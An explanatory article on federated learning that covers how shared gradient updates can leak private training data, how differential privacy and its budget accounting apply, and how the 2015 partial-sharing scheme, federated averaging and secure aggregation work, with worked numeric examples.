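# Joint training of neural networks on private data: what shared updates reveal, and why the method does not fit a single untrusted provider

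## Training one model on data held by many

Joint training lets several holders of private data build one neural network while each keeps its records on its own machines. Most of the literature calls it federated learning, a name that dates from 2016. Each participant (a hospital, a company, a phone) uses its own data to compute how the network should change and sends the result, called an update, to a server. The server combines the updates and sends back an improved network, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. In the first such scheme for deep neural networks, from 2015, participants uploaded only a chosen fraction of their changes. Because participants compute updates from their private records, much of the research since then has studied how much of a record an update reveals.

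### Why one holder's data is too little

Medicine is the standard example. According to *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data*, privacy rules around the world effectively stop hospitals from sharing patient records with one another, and removing names does not fully solve the problem because researchers have found ways to re-identify patients. NIST, the US standards agency, says many organisations also choose not to share data because they worry about a break-in at the central store, misuse by its owner or loss of intellectual property.

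A hospital left with its own records has fewer patients and less variety among them. Some conditions are just too rare: acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, is an example in the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management*. Even a large hospital can end up with a model that works only in its own building. Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, used records of 79,850 operations in Gainesville, Florida, and 28,636 in Jacksonville to predict nine complications of surgery. Their main score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the complication than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a stay of more than 48 hours in intensive care, predicted before the operation, the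 scores were these:

| Training data | Tested in Gainesville | Tested in Jacksonville |
|---|---|---|
| Gainesville alone | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Jacksonville alone | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Both, by joint training | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Both, pooled in one place | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Each hospital's own model performed worse at the other hospital. Part of the reason seems to be that the code for the main surgical procedure was missing from 5% of Gainesville's training records and 36% of Jacksonville's, so the Gainesville model relied on a field that Jacksonville often left blank. The joint model performed well at both hospitals, but it did not beat Jacksonville's own model in Jacksonville. Ren and colleagues suspect that Jacksonville, the smaller hospital, already had enough data to model its own patients.

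Joint training also does not always perform as well as training on pooled data. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* compared the two on scans from patients with pancreatic cancer. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on patients whose cancer had spread to the lymph nodes and its accuracy on patients whose cancer had not. On a Berlin test set, a single-site model scored 0.39, the study's joint method 0.42 and pooled training 0.55, while guessing would score 0.5. The study concludes that its method recovers much of the pooled model's performance, but the Berlin scores are poor support for that.

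Phones are the other standard case. A keyboard that suggests the next word needs to learn from what people really type, which is mostly private messages, and one person types far too little to learn a language from. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards both use joint training. Organisations train in much smaller groups, typically of 2 to 100 participants, which are almost always online and can each take part in every round. With phones, the pool is a million to ten billion devices, and the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, and a given phone will probably take part only once.

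### How a network learns

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, here written w. Training means searching for values of w that make the function's answers good. To say how good they are, one needs a loss: a number that grows with the gap between the network's answer and the correct one. The gradient is the list of numbers, one per parameter, saying how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. Since the gradient points towards higher loss, training moves the other way:

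w := w − α·gradient

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data for every step would be slow, so in practice the computer draws a small random batch of records, takes one step, and draws another. This is called stochastic gradient descent because each random batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. Nearly all the schemes discussed here use this procedure, which *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) describes briefly.

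For example, a model with a single parameter, w, could predict the days a patient will stay in hospital as w·x, where x is a severity score. The loss is the squared error, (w·x − y)², where y is the true number of days. Hospital A has a patient with x = 2 who stayed 6 days, and w starts at 1. The model predicts 2 days, so the loss is 16. The gradient is 2·(w·x − y)·x = 2·(−4)·2 = −16. With α = 0.05, the new parameter is 1 − 0.05·(−16) = 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 days and the loss falls to 5.76.

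### Why gradients from different places can be added

The loss on a set of records is the sum of the losses on the individual records, so its derivative is the sum of their derivatives. Joint training relies on this, because the total is the same no matter where each derivative is computed.

Suppose hospital B has a patient with x = 1 who stayed 2 days. At w = 1 its gradient is 2·(1 − 2)·1 = −2. The server receives −16 from one hospital and −2 from the other, averages them to −9, and sets w to 1 − 0.05·(−9) = 1.45. A computer holding both patients' records would have taken the same step. The combined loss falls from 17 to about 9.9, and neither hospital has sent a severity score or a length of stay.

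The equality holds only if both hospitals compute their gradients at the same w. If A's gradient is an average over 300 records and B's over 100, the server must also weight them three to one. When participants take several steps on their own before reporting, as in federated averaging (2016), they send fewer messages, but the match is no longer exact.

Real networks have millions or billions of parameters, and a full gradient has one entry for each. When the batch is one photograph of a few thousand pixels, the update contains far more numbers than the photograph. It is therefore unwise to assume that an update is a summary that has lost the details, though its size alone doesn't prove that it leaks them. Avent and colleagues state that the basic form of joint training carries no formal guarantee of privacy, and that one can construct cases in which the old model and one participant's gradient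 are enough to infer a training example.

### Who sees what

The server has access to the most information. Without further protection, it receives every participant's update in every round, and it has the model from which each participant started. A participant has its own data and the versions of the shared model that the server sends it, which already combine the other participants' contributions. A user of the finished model has access only to that model, and the degree of access varies. Someone who queries it through an app gets answers, while someone who takes full control of a phone with the model on it can read the parameters.

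Data can therefore leak at two points, and CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), an explainer the UK government unit wrote with NIST, groups the defences accordingly. Input privacy hides the updates from whoever combines them, for example through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Output privacy limits what the trained model reveals. A scheme can have one without the other. For example, a network that has memorised a patient's record can still reveal it even if the updates were perfectly hidden.

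How much a party can learn also depends on whether it follows the protocol. An honest-but-curious server follows it, leaving the model, loss and training procedure unchanged, but tries to reconstruct the data from the updates it receives. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), most deployed systems assume this kind of server. A malicious server breaks the protocol, for instance by altering the parameters of the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. A protection proved against an honest-but-curious server may fail completely against a malicious one.

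A participant can also be curious, meaning that it trains as instructed but examines the successive models for traces of other participants' data. These traces are faint when there are many participants, but when there are only two, one may be able to work out the other's gradient. If the server in the worked example publishes the new w, hospital B can recover the average gradient, −9, double it and subtract its own, −2, to get hospital A's gradient exactly. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, also counts as curious a participant who intercepts messages between others and the server, and it lists malicious participants who sabotage the training. These parties can also work together, for example when whoever watches the server also controls some of the participants.

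All of these roles require the data holder to run its own part of the training with code it has reason to trust. That condition is not met when a single provider supplies the code, the machines or both.

### Three kinds of leak

Reconstruction means recovering the training data itself. For example, a server receives an update that a clinic computed from one chest X-ray and recreates the X-ray from it. CDEI reprints handwritten digits that researchers extracted from updates this way, along with nearly perfect copies of other training images.

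Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, but learning that it was used can reveal something more. In an example from NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the model comes from a study of patients with a rare disease, so learning that a neighbour's record was used reveals the neighbour's diagnosis. Training lowers the model's loss on the records it uses, so a common method is to compute the loss on the record in question and answer "yes" if it is unusually low.

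Property inference means learning something about the training data that the model was never meant to capture. De Cristofaro gives the example of Bob, whose photographs help train a network to classify faces by gender. An attacker works out that Alice appears in some of Bob's photographs, a fact unrelated to the task. NIST uses the term for facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute. A hospital or company might want to keep such facts confidential even when no individual is exposed.

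### Differential privacy

Attacks show that a particular system leaks; their failure does not show that it is safe. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker tries. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a single extra record. Let f be a computation with some randomness in it, such as training with added noise, and let O be any set of possible outputs. Then f is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and O,

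Pr[f(D) in O] ≤ exp(ε)·Pr[f(D′) in O]

Either dataset can be D, so the bound applies in both directions, and the extra record cannot make any outcome much more or much less likely. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the output would be independent of the data and therefore useless. The table gives the largest ratio allowed at larger values of ε. Its last column shows how confident an observer could become that the record was included, after starting with a 50% belief that it was.

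| ε | Largest ratio, exp(ε) | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.718 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Taken literally, the guarantee at ε = 10 is close to no guarantee. Yet *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls values under one strong and values below ten reasonable, and NIST notes that the 2020 US census release used 19.61. Part of the justification is that the definition assumes a worst-case attacker, who has unlimited computing power and already holds every other record. Real attackers have much less computing power and data, so the real leak may be far below the bound. But that is an empirical claim about known attacks, and the mathematical guarantee was meant to avoid depending on such claims. NIST recommends testing a trained model with actual attacks alongside the theory.

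Most work on neural networks uses a slightly weaker form, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. The ε bound can then fail with a small probability. The usual advice is to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

Two properties make the definition practical. Further calculation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. And when several private computations use the same data, their total privacy budget is at most the sum of their individual budgets. This sum can grow large in joint training, reaching 100 after a thousand rounds at ε = 0.1 each, so researchers have put much effort into finding tighter bounds on the total.

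The guarantee limits only what someone can learn from the output of f. If f is the whole training run and its output is the finished model, the guarantee does not apply to a server that has seen the individual updates. Differential privacy limits membership inference and reconstruction by definition, but NIST reports negative results when researchers tried it against property inference. This is to be expected, because removing one record hardly changes the proportion of patients with some attribute.

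Everything above depends on what counts as "a record". Under record-level privacy, it is one training example, such as a message or a scan; under participant-level privacy, it is everything that one participant holds. The difference matters when people contribute more than once. Ponomareva and colleagues describe customers who mention the same account number in many conversations with a bank's assistant. Hiding any one conversation does not hide the account number. An attacker may also be less interested in single records than in whether a person's data was used at all, which *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, lists as a separate attack called subject inference.

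A record-level guarantee also gives each person some protection, but that protection weakens quickly as the person contributes more records. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) gives an example in which a model has record-level ε = 2 and each user contributes at most 20 examples. The implied guarantee for a whole user is ε = 40, which raises the permitted ratio of output probabilities from about 7 to more than 10¹⁷.

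Protecting a whole participant directly is feasible with phones, because a million others remain when one drops out. It is much harder with hospitals. Ponomareva and colleagues say the methods they survey need tens of thousands of protected units, and no consortium has that many hospitals. The Florida study had two, in Gainesville and Jacksonville. A model that concealed whether Jacksonville took part would have to be nearly the same as one Gainesville could train alone, which would defeat the purpose of training together.

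## 2015: sharing a fraction of the parameters

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, which Shokri and Shmatikov presented at an ACM security conference in October 2015, described the first scheme for training a deep network jointly on private data. At the time, companies such as Google and Facebook trained networks on photos and voice recordings collected from users, who could neither delete them nor control what the company learned from them. Cryptographers could already compute on inputs that stayed hidden from everyone involved, but their methods were slow, and nobody had yet shown how to train deep networks with them. Shokri and Shmatikov proposed running ordinary training and sharing only a small part of the result, which required much less computation.

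Gradient descent has a separate update rule for each parameter, so a learner can change some parameters in a step and leave the rest alone. The changes also differ greatly in size, because a given batch of records affects some parameters a lot and others hardly at all. A participant that shares only its largest changes might therefore pass on most of what it has learned.

### One round of the protocol

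The participants first agree on the structure of the network and on what it should learn. The server keeps a global copy of the parameters, and each participant keeps a local copy. In each round, a participant does the following:

1. It downloads a fraction θd of the global parameters and overwrites its own values with them.
2. It trains for one epoch, meaning one full pass over its own records, in small batches as usual.
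3. For each parameter, it subtracts the value before training from the value after. (The paper calls these differences gradients, although each one adds up many steps.)
4. It selects at most a fraction θu of the changes. Either it takes the largest ones, ignoring sign, or it takes a random sample of those whose size exceeds a threshold τ.
5. It clips each selected change to the range [−γ, γ] and uploads it, with random noise if the participants want more protection.

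Suppose a network has five parameters, and local training changes them by 0.0004, −0.0030, 0.00005, 0.0012 and −0.0002. If the upload fraction θu is 40%, the participant may upload two of these changes. Choosing the two largest in magnitude gives −0.0030 and 0.0012, which are clipped to −0.001 and 0.001 when the bound γ is 0.001. Under the random rule with a threshold τ of 0.0001, only the third change is too small, so the participant might instead upload 0.0004 and −0.0002, which need no clipping. The paper's experiments use these values of γ and τ.

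The server adds each uploaded change to the corresponding global parameter and raises that parameter's counter by one. It can occasionally multiply all the counters by a decay factor (0.8 in the experiments) so that recent uploads count for more. When a participant asks for only some of the parameters, the server sends those with the highest counters. In the plotted joint-training runs, however, every participant downloaded all the parameters, so the counters did not affect which ones were sent.

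Participants can follow several schedules. In round robin they take turns in a fixed order, and each one downloads, trains and uploads before the next begins. If they share all their changes and none is large enough to clip, this amounts to passing a single network from one dataset to the next, which is close to ordinary training on pooled data. However, everyone has to wait for the slowest participant. A random order gave very similar results to round robin. In the asynchronous schedule nobody waits, so the global parameters may change while a participant is still training on an older version. The experiments simulated this by giving each participant the previous epoch's parameters with probability one half.

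Shokri and Shmatikov argue that this disorder helps because the extra randomness keeps a participant from settling on parameters that suit only its own records. This is plausible, but the orderly round-robin schedule produced the highest accuracy, so the results are better evidence that the method tolerates disorder than that it benefits from it.

The scheme also needs little bandwidth. For 90 participants who each upload 10% of a network with 140,106 parameters, the paper reports total uploads of 38.5 megabytes per epoch. But its calculation, 90 × 14,010 × 32, gives bits, so the correct total is about 5 megabytes. Downloading the full network adds about 50 megabytes across all participants.

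### Accuracy

The experiments used two standard image datasets, each with 10,000 test images. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training. SVHN has photographs of house numbers from Google Street View, and the researchers used 100,000 of them for training. They trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, and a simpler fully connected network on each dataset. The table gives the highest accuracy, in per cent, for different fractions of the parameters shared.

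| Network and images | All parameters, pooled data | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | One participant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.17 | 99.14 | 98.71 | 96.45 | 93.16 |
| Convolutional, SVHN | 92.99 | 93.12 | 89.86 | 74.81 | 81.82 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.10 | 98.00 | 97.07 | 91.71 | 88.32 |
| Fully connected, SVHN | 84.76 | 83.94 | 78.33 | 65.42 | 51.36 |

The convolutional results for 10% and 1% come from a test of selective descent, in which a single learner with all the data computes a gradient at each step and applies only its largest entries. The paper's introduction presents them as the accuracy when participants share that much of their parameters. The test shows that a network can learn well from partial steps, which the joint scheme depends on, but it has no separate datasets, uploads or schedule, so it doesn't test the joint scheme itself.

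The joint runs had 30, 90 or 150 participants, and the paper reports their results as curves. With round robin, accuracy came close to that of pooled training. Sharing even 1% of the parameters gave better accuracy than training alone, and the fraction shared affected accuracy more than the number of participants did. The asynchronous schedule also produced accurate models. These results broadly support the headline claim for joint training, but the exact percentages come from a different experiment.

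The participants in these runs were much more alike than real ones would be. Each received a random 1% of the training set, which was 600 images for MNIST and 1,000 for SVHN. With 150 participants, some must have held the same images. Everyone had roughly the same mix of digits, written or photographed in the same range of styles. The 2015 experiments did not include the kind of difference that separated the two Florida hospitals.

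Some of the gaps in the table are also too small to interpret. On MNIST, the difference between 99.14% and 99.17% is three test images. On SVHN, sharing 10% beat the full update by 13 images out of 10,000. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, although the authors may be right to suggest that partial updates stop the network from memorising its training data.

On SVHN at 0.1%, the convolutional network reached 74.81% accuracy, well below the 81.82% of a participant training alone on 1,000 images. The gap is far too large to be chance. The network was trained on all 100,000 images, but only about 314 of its 313,546 parameters could change at each step, a restriction the lone participant did not have. The fully connected network still beat solitary training at 0.1%, so the smallest useful fraction depends on the network. Shokri and Shmatikov suggest that participants choose such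 settings by practising on a public dataset.

### Noise on the uploads

An upload can leak information through the values it contains and through the choice of which parameters to include. The method limits both leaks by adding differential privacy at the level of single records. The amount of noise this takes depends on the sensitivity of a computation, the most that one record can change its result. Nobody knows how to calculate that for the training of a deep network. Clipping each value to the range from −γ to γ avoids the problem, because one record can then change the value by at most 2γ.

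The selection uses the sparse vector technique, an existing method for finding which of many private values exceed a threshold. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) explains why the technique saves so much of the privacy budget. It adds noise to the threshold once, adds fresh noise to each value, and reports only whether the noisy value is above or below the noisy threshold. Each "above" answer uses some of the budget, but additional "below" answers use none.

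The "below" answers use no extra privacy budget because they all share one noisy threshold. Suppose one record can change each value by at most Δ. If all the values in a set are below some threshold, then after that record is added or removed, they are all below a threshold that is higher by Δ. The noise makes these two thresholds almost equally likely, with a ratio of at most exp(ε₁), regardless of the number of values. An "above" answer needs the threshold to move the other way, so it needs its own noise and budget.

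In the 2015 scheme, ε is the privacy budget of one participant for one epoch, and c is the largest number of changes it may upload. Each upload gets ε/c. The participant adds noise to the threshold, picks a parameter at random, and compares its noisy change with the noisy threshold. If the change is too small, the participant picks another parameter and keeps the same noisy threshold. If the change is large enough, the participant adds new noise to the value, uploads it, and draws new noise for the threshold. The selection uses eight ninths of each upload's budget, and the released value uses one ninth.

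This part of the design has a sound basis. Lyu and colleagues examined six versions of the sparse vector technique and found that four did not give the privacy they promised, including three that gave no finite guarantee. One mistake was to publish the same noisy value that had passed the test, which reveals something about the threshold. Shokri and Shmatikov avoided this by drawing new noise for the release, and Lyu and colleagues list their paper among those that used a correctly proved version. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives a machine-checked proof of a version in which the questions are fixed in advance.

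The method adds more noise than it needs to. Lyu and colleagues show that drawing a new threshold after every "above" answer is unnecessary and requires larger threshold noise. They also found that the exponential mechanism, which picks an item at random with odds that rise steeply with its value, works better when all the values are available before selection starts, as they are at the end of an epoch. In their tests, it found the largest values more accurately.

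A more serious problem is that the protocol's description and pseudocode put clipping and adding noise in different orders. In the description, Shokri and Shmatikov clip a change and then add noise. Their pseudocode clips the change for the threshold test, but for the release it adds noise to the unclipped change and clips the sum. A record could then move the value by far more than 2γ before noise is added, and the proof would no longer apply. Clipping first is a simple fix, and the calculations below assume it. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which introduced a different way to train with noise, also notes that the scheme relies on an estimate of sensitivity where a hard guarantee was possible.

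### Adding up the privacy budget

The paper's plots show accuracy against the privacy budget per parameter, ε/c, from 0.001 to 100. Because a participant uploads thousands of parameters and one record can affect all of them, the overall protection for that record can be much weaker than a value of 0.001 makes it look.

The convolutional network for MNIST has 105,506 parameters, so uploading 10% means 10,551 values. At an ε of 0.001 per value, the total is 10.6 per epoch. An ε of that size allows a single record to make some outcome about 38,000 times as likely. Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022) note in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* that Dwork recommends an ε of at most 1, and that another inventor of differential privacy reportedly called values as high as 14 pointless. The 2015 paper does not give the number of epochs in the runs with noise,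 but its plots of learning without noise extend to 80 epochs, for which simple addition gives a total ε of about 840.

Simple addition is the most pessimistic way to count. It assumes that every upload leaks as much as it possibly can and always in the same direction. With random noise, some uploads reveal more and some less, so the total is very likely to be smaller. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, list several bounds that take this into account and accept a small probability δ of failure. One of them, for k uploads with a budget of ε₀ each, is

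total ε = ε₀·√(2k·ln(1/δ)) + k·ε₀²/2

For 80 epochs, k is about 844,000. With ε₀ = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives a budget of 4.8, compared with 840 under simple addition for the same noise. Many practitioners would accept a budget below 5.

Uploads with that much noise are almost useless for learning. One ninth of ε₀ is allocated to the released value, whose sensitivity is 2γ, so the average size of the noise is 18γ/ε₀. At ε₀ = 0.001, that is 18,000 times the largest change a participant can send. After clipping, nearly every upload is then either γ or −γ, so it conveys only a direction. For a true change of size γ, that direction is correct with probability 1 − ½·exp(−ε₀/18). The table compares this probability with the budget over 80 epochs.

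| Budget per upload | Chance of the correct direction | Total ε by simple addition | Total ε by the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.003% | 840 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 50.03% | 8,400 | 86 |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 84,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 | 52.7% | 840,000 | 430,000 |

Adding up many uploads recovers some of the signal. With 150 participants and 80 epochs, each parameter receives about 1,200 uploads. If every participant's true change were as large as possible and in the same direction, a budget of 1 per upload would give about 65 more uploads in the correct direction than in the wrong one. Random fluctuations would be about 35, so the network could learn something. At a budget of 0.001, the expected surplus would be less than a tenth of one upload. This is consistent with Shokri and Shmatikov's observation that training with noise beat training alone when many participants each shared a large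 fraction of their changes. But sharing a larger fraction takes more uploads, which increases the total budget.

Better accounting therefore helps only where the noise is already too heavy for learning. When the noise is light enough for learning, the total ε stays enormous under either method. Jayaraman and Evans point out that a tighter analysis does not itself change the noise, and that privacy depends only on the noise. A tighter analysis allows a smaller stated ε for the same noise, or less noise for the same ε. Later methods also gained from using a small random sample of records at each step, since a record that is usually absent leaks less. The 2015 scheme cannot gain much this way, because each upload summarises a full pass over the participant's data.

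Later authors reached different totals for the privacy loss, depending on which setting they took from the plots and what they multiplied it by. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* puts the loss on MNIST at more than several thousand per participant. Jayaraman and Evans list 369,200 for both datasets. In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) use the SVHN result of about 92% accuracy, where the privacy loss is more than 2 per parameter. They multiply this by 300,000 parameters to get over 600,000, which they say "guarantees no meaningful privacy". By the 2015 paper's definition of ε, that total covers only a single epoch.

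A bound this large does not show that the uploads leak much. Jayaraman and Evans mention that attacks looking for memorised patterns in a trained model failed against noise with an ε of a billion. Light noise can defeat a particular attack, but a privacy budget of 600,000 gives participants no assurance against other attacks.

Much of the trouble comes from treating each parameter separately. If each of the 10,551 parameters can change by up to 2γ, the worst case is a record that changes them all by that much, which no real record is likely to do. Limiting a record's combined effect on all the parameters rules that case out. Shokri and Shmatikov expected such a limit to bring large savings but left it to future work. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* used one the following year, on data held in one place, and reached 97% accuracy on MNIST with ε = 8 for the entire training run. Researchers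 later adapted the approach to hide a participant's entire dataset, whereas the 2015 noise was meant to hide one record at a time.

### What was proved and what was assumed

"Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning" divides the possible leaks into direct and indirect ones. It says there is no direct leakage, which is true by construction because records stay on the participant's machine, where the participant can delete them at any time. Each participant also gets its own copy of the model, so it can use the model without showing anyone its questions or the answers. And because all participants agree on the learning objective and run the training themselves, nobody can secretly use their data to learn something else. These are advantages over sending all the data to a company.

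When no noise is added, the argument against indirect leakage is that a participant reveals only a tiny fraction of its parameters. The authors conclude that the system is already much more private than existing approaches, but they ran no attacks and did not otherwise measure what the uploads reveal. At 10% for 80 epochs, a participant uploads about 844,000 numbers, while its 600 images contain 614,400 pixel values. Those numbers are changes accumulated over many images, so the comparison does not prove that anyone could recover the images. It does show that sharing only 10% is no proof of safety, especially when the participant chooses the changes on which its data had the most effect. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Weight Transmission* (Phong and Phuong, 2018) cites work showing that even the selected changes can leak information about local data, and later attacks reconstructed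 whole training records from updates.

With noise, the privacy guarantee is proven, provided that participants clip their updates before adding the noise and that one accepts the total ε. As the paper claims, the guarantee holds whether or not the server is trustworthy, because participants add the noise before anything leaves their machines. The paper also suggests, but does not implement, anonymous uploads, which would prevent a curious server from linking a participant's updates across rounds.

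The scheme assumes that participants may be curious but are "not actively malicious". Shokri and Shmatikov consider this reasonable for a group of medical institutions training an image classifier together. However, Phong and Phuong point out that anyone who knows the global parameters before and after an upload can subtract one from the other to obtain that upload. In round robin, the participants just before and just after a hospital hold these two versions, so if they are curious and cooperate, they can see everything the hospital sent. The 2015 analysis does not cover participants that break the rules, and in 2017 researchers showed that such a participant could extract information about the others' data.

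## 2016–2017: averaging models and adding up updates unseen

The server in the 2015 scheme could read everything participants uploaded. Two designs from 2017, one by Google and one by a group of Japanese cryptographers, let the server add updates together without reading them. Google intended its design for federated averaging, a training method it had introduced the year before so that phones could send fewer messages.

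### Federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the Google paper that introduced the term federated learning, explains why it is difficult to train a network on phones. What one person types is not typical of what everyone types, and some people type far more than others. A phone will usually join only while it is charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and it uploads at 1 megabyte per second or less. But its processor is fast relative to the small dataset it holds, so McMahan and colleagues had each phone do more computing to reduce the number of training rounds.

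One round works like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each chosen participant divides its records into batches and makes several passes over them, taking one gradient step per batch.
3. It sends its new parameters back.
4. The server averages the returned models, weighting each by the participant's number of records. The average is the starting point for the next round.

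A participant that makes five passes over 600 records in batches of 10 takes 300 training steps between messages. In the baseline method, each participant instead computes one gradient on all its data and sends it.

Federated averaging and gradient averaging give the same result when everyone takes a single step on all their data. In the earlier example with two hospitals, one step takes hospital A to w = 1.8 and hospital B to 1.1, which average to 1.45, as before. If both hospitals take a second step before reporting, A reaches 2.28 and B reaches 1.19, which average to 1.735. Two rounds of gradient averaging would have reached 1.7875, so federated averaging gets nearly as far with half the messages.

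Too much local training makes the averaged model worse. If each hospital continues until it fits its own patient perfectly, A ends at 3 and B at 2, so the average is 2.5, but the best value for the two patients together is 2.8. More rounds would not help, because the hospitals would return to 3 and 2 from any starting point. McMahan and colleagues found similarly that when they trained a network on Shakespeare's plays with very many local passes, progress could stall or even reverse.

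Averaging two neural networks does not always produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network. Federated averaging relies on this effect by starting every participant in a round from the same model.

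### How many rounds it saves

The table shows how many rounds each method needed to reach a target accuracy, with federated averaging at the best setting McMahan and colleagues report.

| Task and target | Each participant's data | One gradient per round | Federated averaging | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 99% | 600 random images | 626 | 18 | 35 |
| Handwritten digits, 99% | 600 images, mostly of two digits | 483 | 173 | 2.8 |
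| Small colour photographs, 80% | 500 random images | 3,750 | 280 | 13 |
| Next character in Shakespeare, 54% | An equal random share | 2,488 | 192 | 13 |
| Next character in Shakespeare, 54% | The lines of one role | 3,906 | 41 | 95 |
| Next word in social media posts, 10.5% | One author's posts | 820 | 35 | 23 |

The paper's abstract reports a 10- to 100-fold reduction in rounds. That fits every row except the one where participants held mostly two digits each. In that row, three of the eight settings for federated averaging were slower than the baseline, and the worst took 1,000 rounds, compared with 483 for the baseline.

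In the Shakespeare test, however, dividing the text unevenly by role made federated averaging faster. McMahan and colleagues suspect this is because a few roles have many lines, which makes local training more useful. The kind of unevenness probably matters too, since Hamlet and a minor character speak much the same English, whereas a participant with only 3s and 7s has no examples of a 5. In *No Peek*, a survey of private training methods, Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) say that performance "drops sharply" when participants' data differ, although they also mention newer work with better results. The Shakespeare result suggests that their claim is too strong as a general rule.

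The ratios compare only the number of rounds, and fewer rounds can require much more computing. In the 18-round run, each chosen participant took about 1,200 steps per round, for about 21,600 sequential steps in total, compared with 626 for the baseline. Fewer rounds are worth the extra computing on a phone that is charging overnight. The researchers also tried about a dozen learning rates for each setting and reported the best result. A company training on real phones would need extra rounds to do the same.

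Adding more participants to each round helped much less than adding local steps. For a simple digit-recognition network trained on randomly divided data, going from one participant per round to ten cut the number of rounds from 316 to 87. Using all 100 cut it only to 70, so waiting for everyone brings little benefit.

### What the server gained

In the 2015 scheme, participants chose which changes to upload, and in the asynchronous version they also chose when. Under federated averaging, the server selects who takes part in each round, and those participants return all their parameters. The server has the model it sent out, so it can subtract that model from each reply to get the participant's full update.

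Shokri and Shmatikov had argued that participants were safer because they shared so little. McMahan and colleagues argued instead that the server could delete each update as soon as it had used it, and that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. The second argument is true but weak, since the same is true of a complete copy of the data. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that an update can be very revealing. If a model's inputs are word counts, for example, the nonzero entries of the gradient show exactly which words a person typed. The researchers expected a sum of many gradients from a more complex network to be harder to attack, and they named cryptographic protection as future work.

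### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the average of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol that gives the server the sum of the updates and hides the individual ones. The sum might reveal that somebody in a large group had typed a certain word, but not who.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have the updates 5, 3 and −2. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know: 7 for Ana and Ben, 4 for Ana and Cleo, and 9 for Ben and Cleo. In each pair, the person whose name comes first alphabetically adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

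| Participant | Update | Masks | Server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | +7 + 4 | 16 |
| Ben | 3 | −7 + 9 | 5 |
| Cleo | −2 | −4 − 9 | −15 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Every mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and the server gets the correct sum, 6.

Small masks like these would still reveal something about the updates. If the server's operator knew that every mask was between 0 and 10, they could work out from the 16 that Ana's update was at least −4. The real protocol avoids this by using whole numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. On a clock with 100 positions, Cleo's −15 becomes 85, and the total of 106 becomes 6. If each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, the 16 is equally likely whatever Ana's update is.

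A real update has a separate number for each parameter, so each pair needs a very long list of masks, and sending such lists would take far too much bandwidth. Instead, each participant creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys around. Ana combines her secret key with Ben's public key, and Ben combines his secret key with Ana's public key. Both get the same number, which the server cannot feasibly compute from the public keys alone. This is Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard method from 1976. Ana and Ben then seed a random-number generator with that number, so both get the same list of masks.

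#### When a phone disappears

Phones often lose their connection halfway through. If Cleo drops out before sending anything, the server has 16 + 5 = 21. The correct sum for Ana and Ben is 8, and the extra 13 comes from the masks they share with Cleo.

To prepare for this, every participant splits its secret key among the others using Shamir's secret sharing. For example, to share the number 12 so that any two people can recover it, a participant picks a random line that passes through 12 at x = 0, such as 12 + 5x. The shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the 12, but one share alone is consistent with any starting number. The real scheme also uses wrap-around arithmetic here. For a higher threshold t, it replaces the line with a curve that takes t points to determine.

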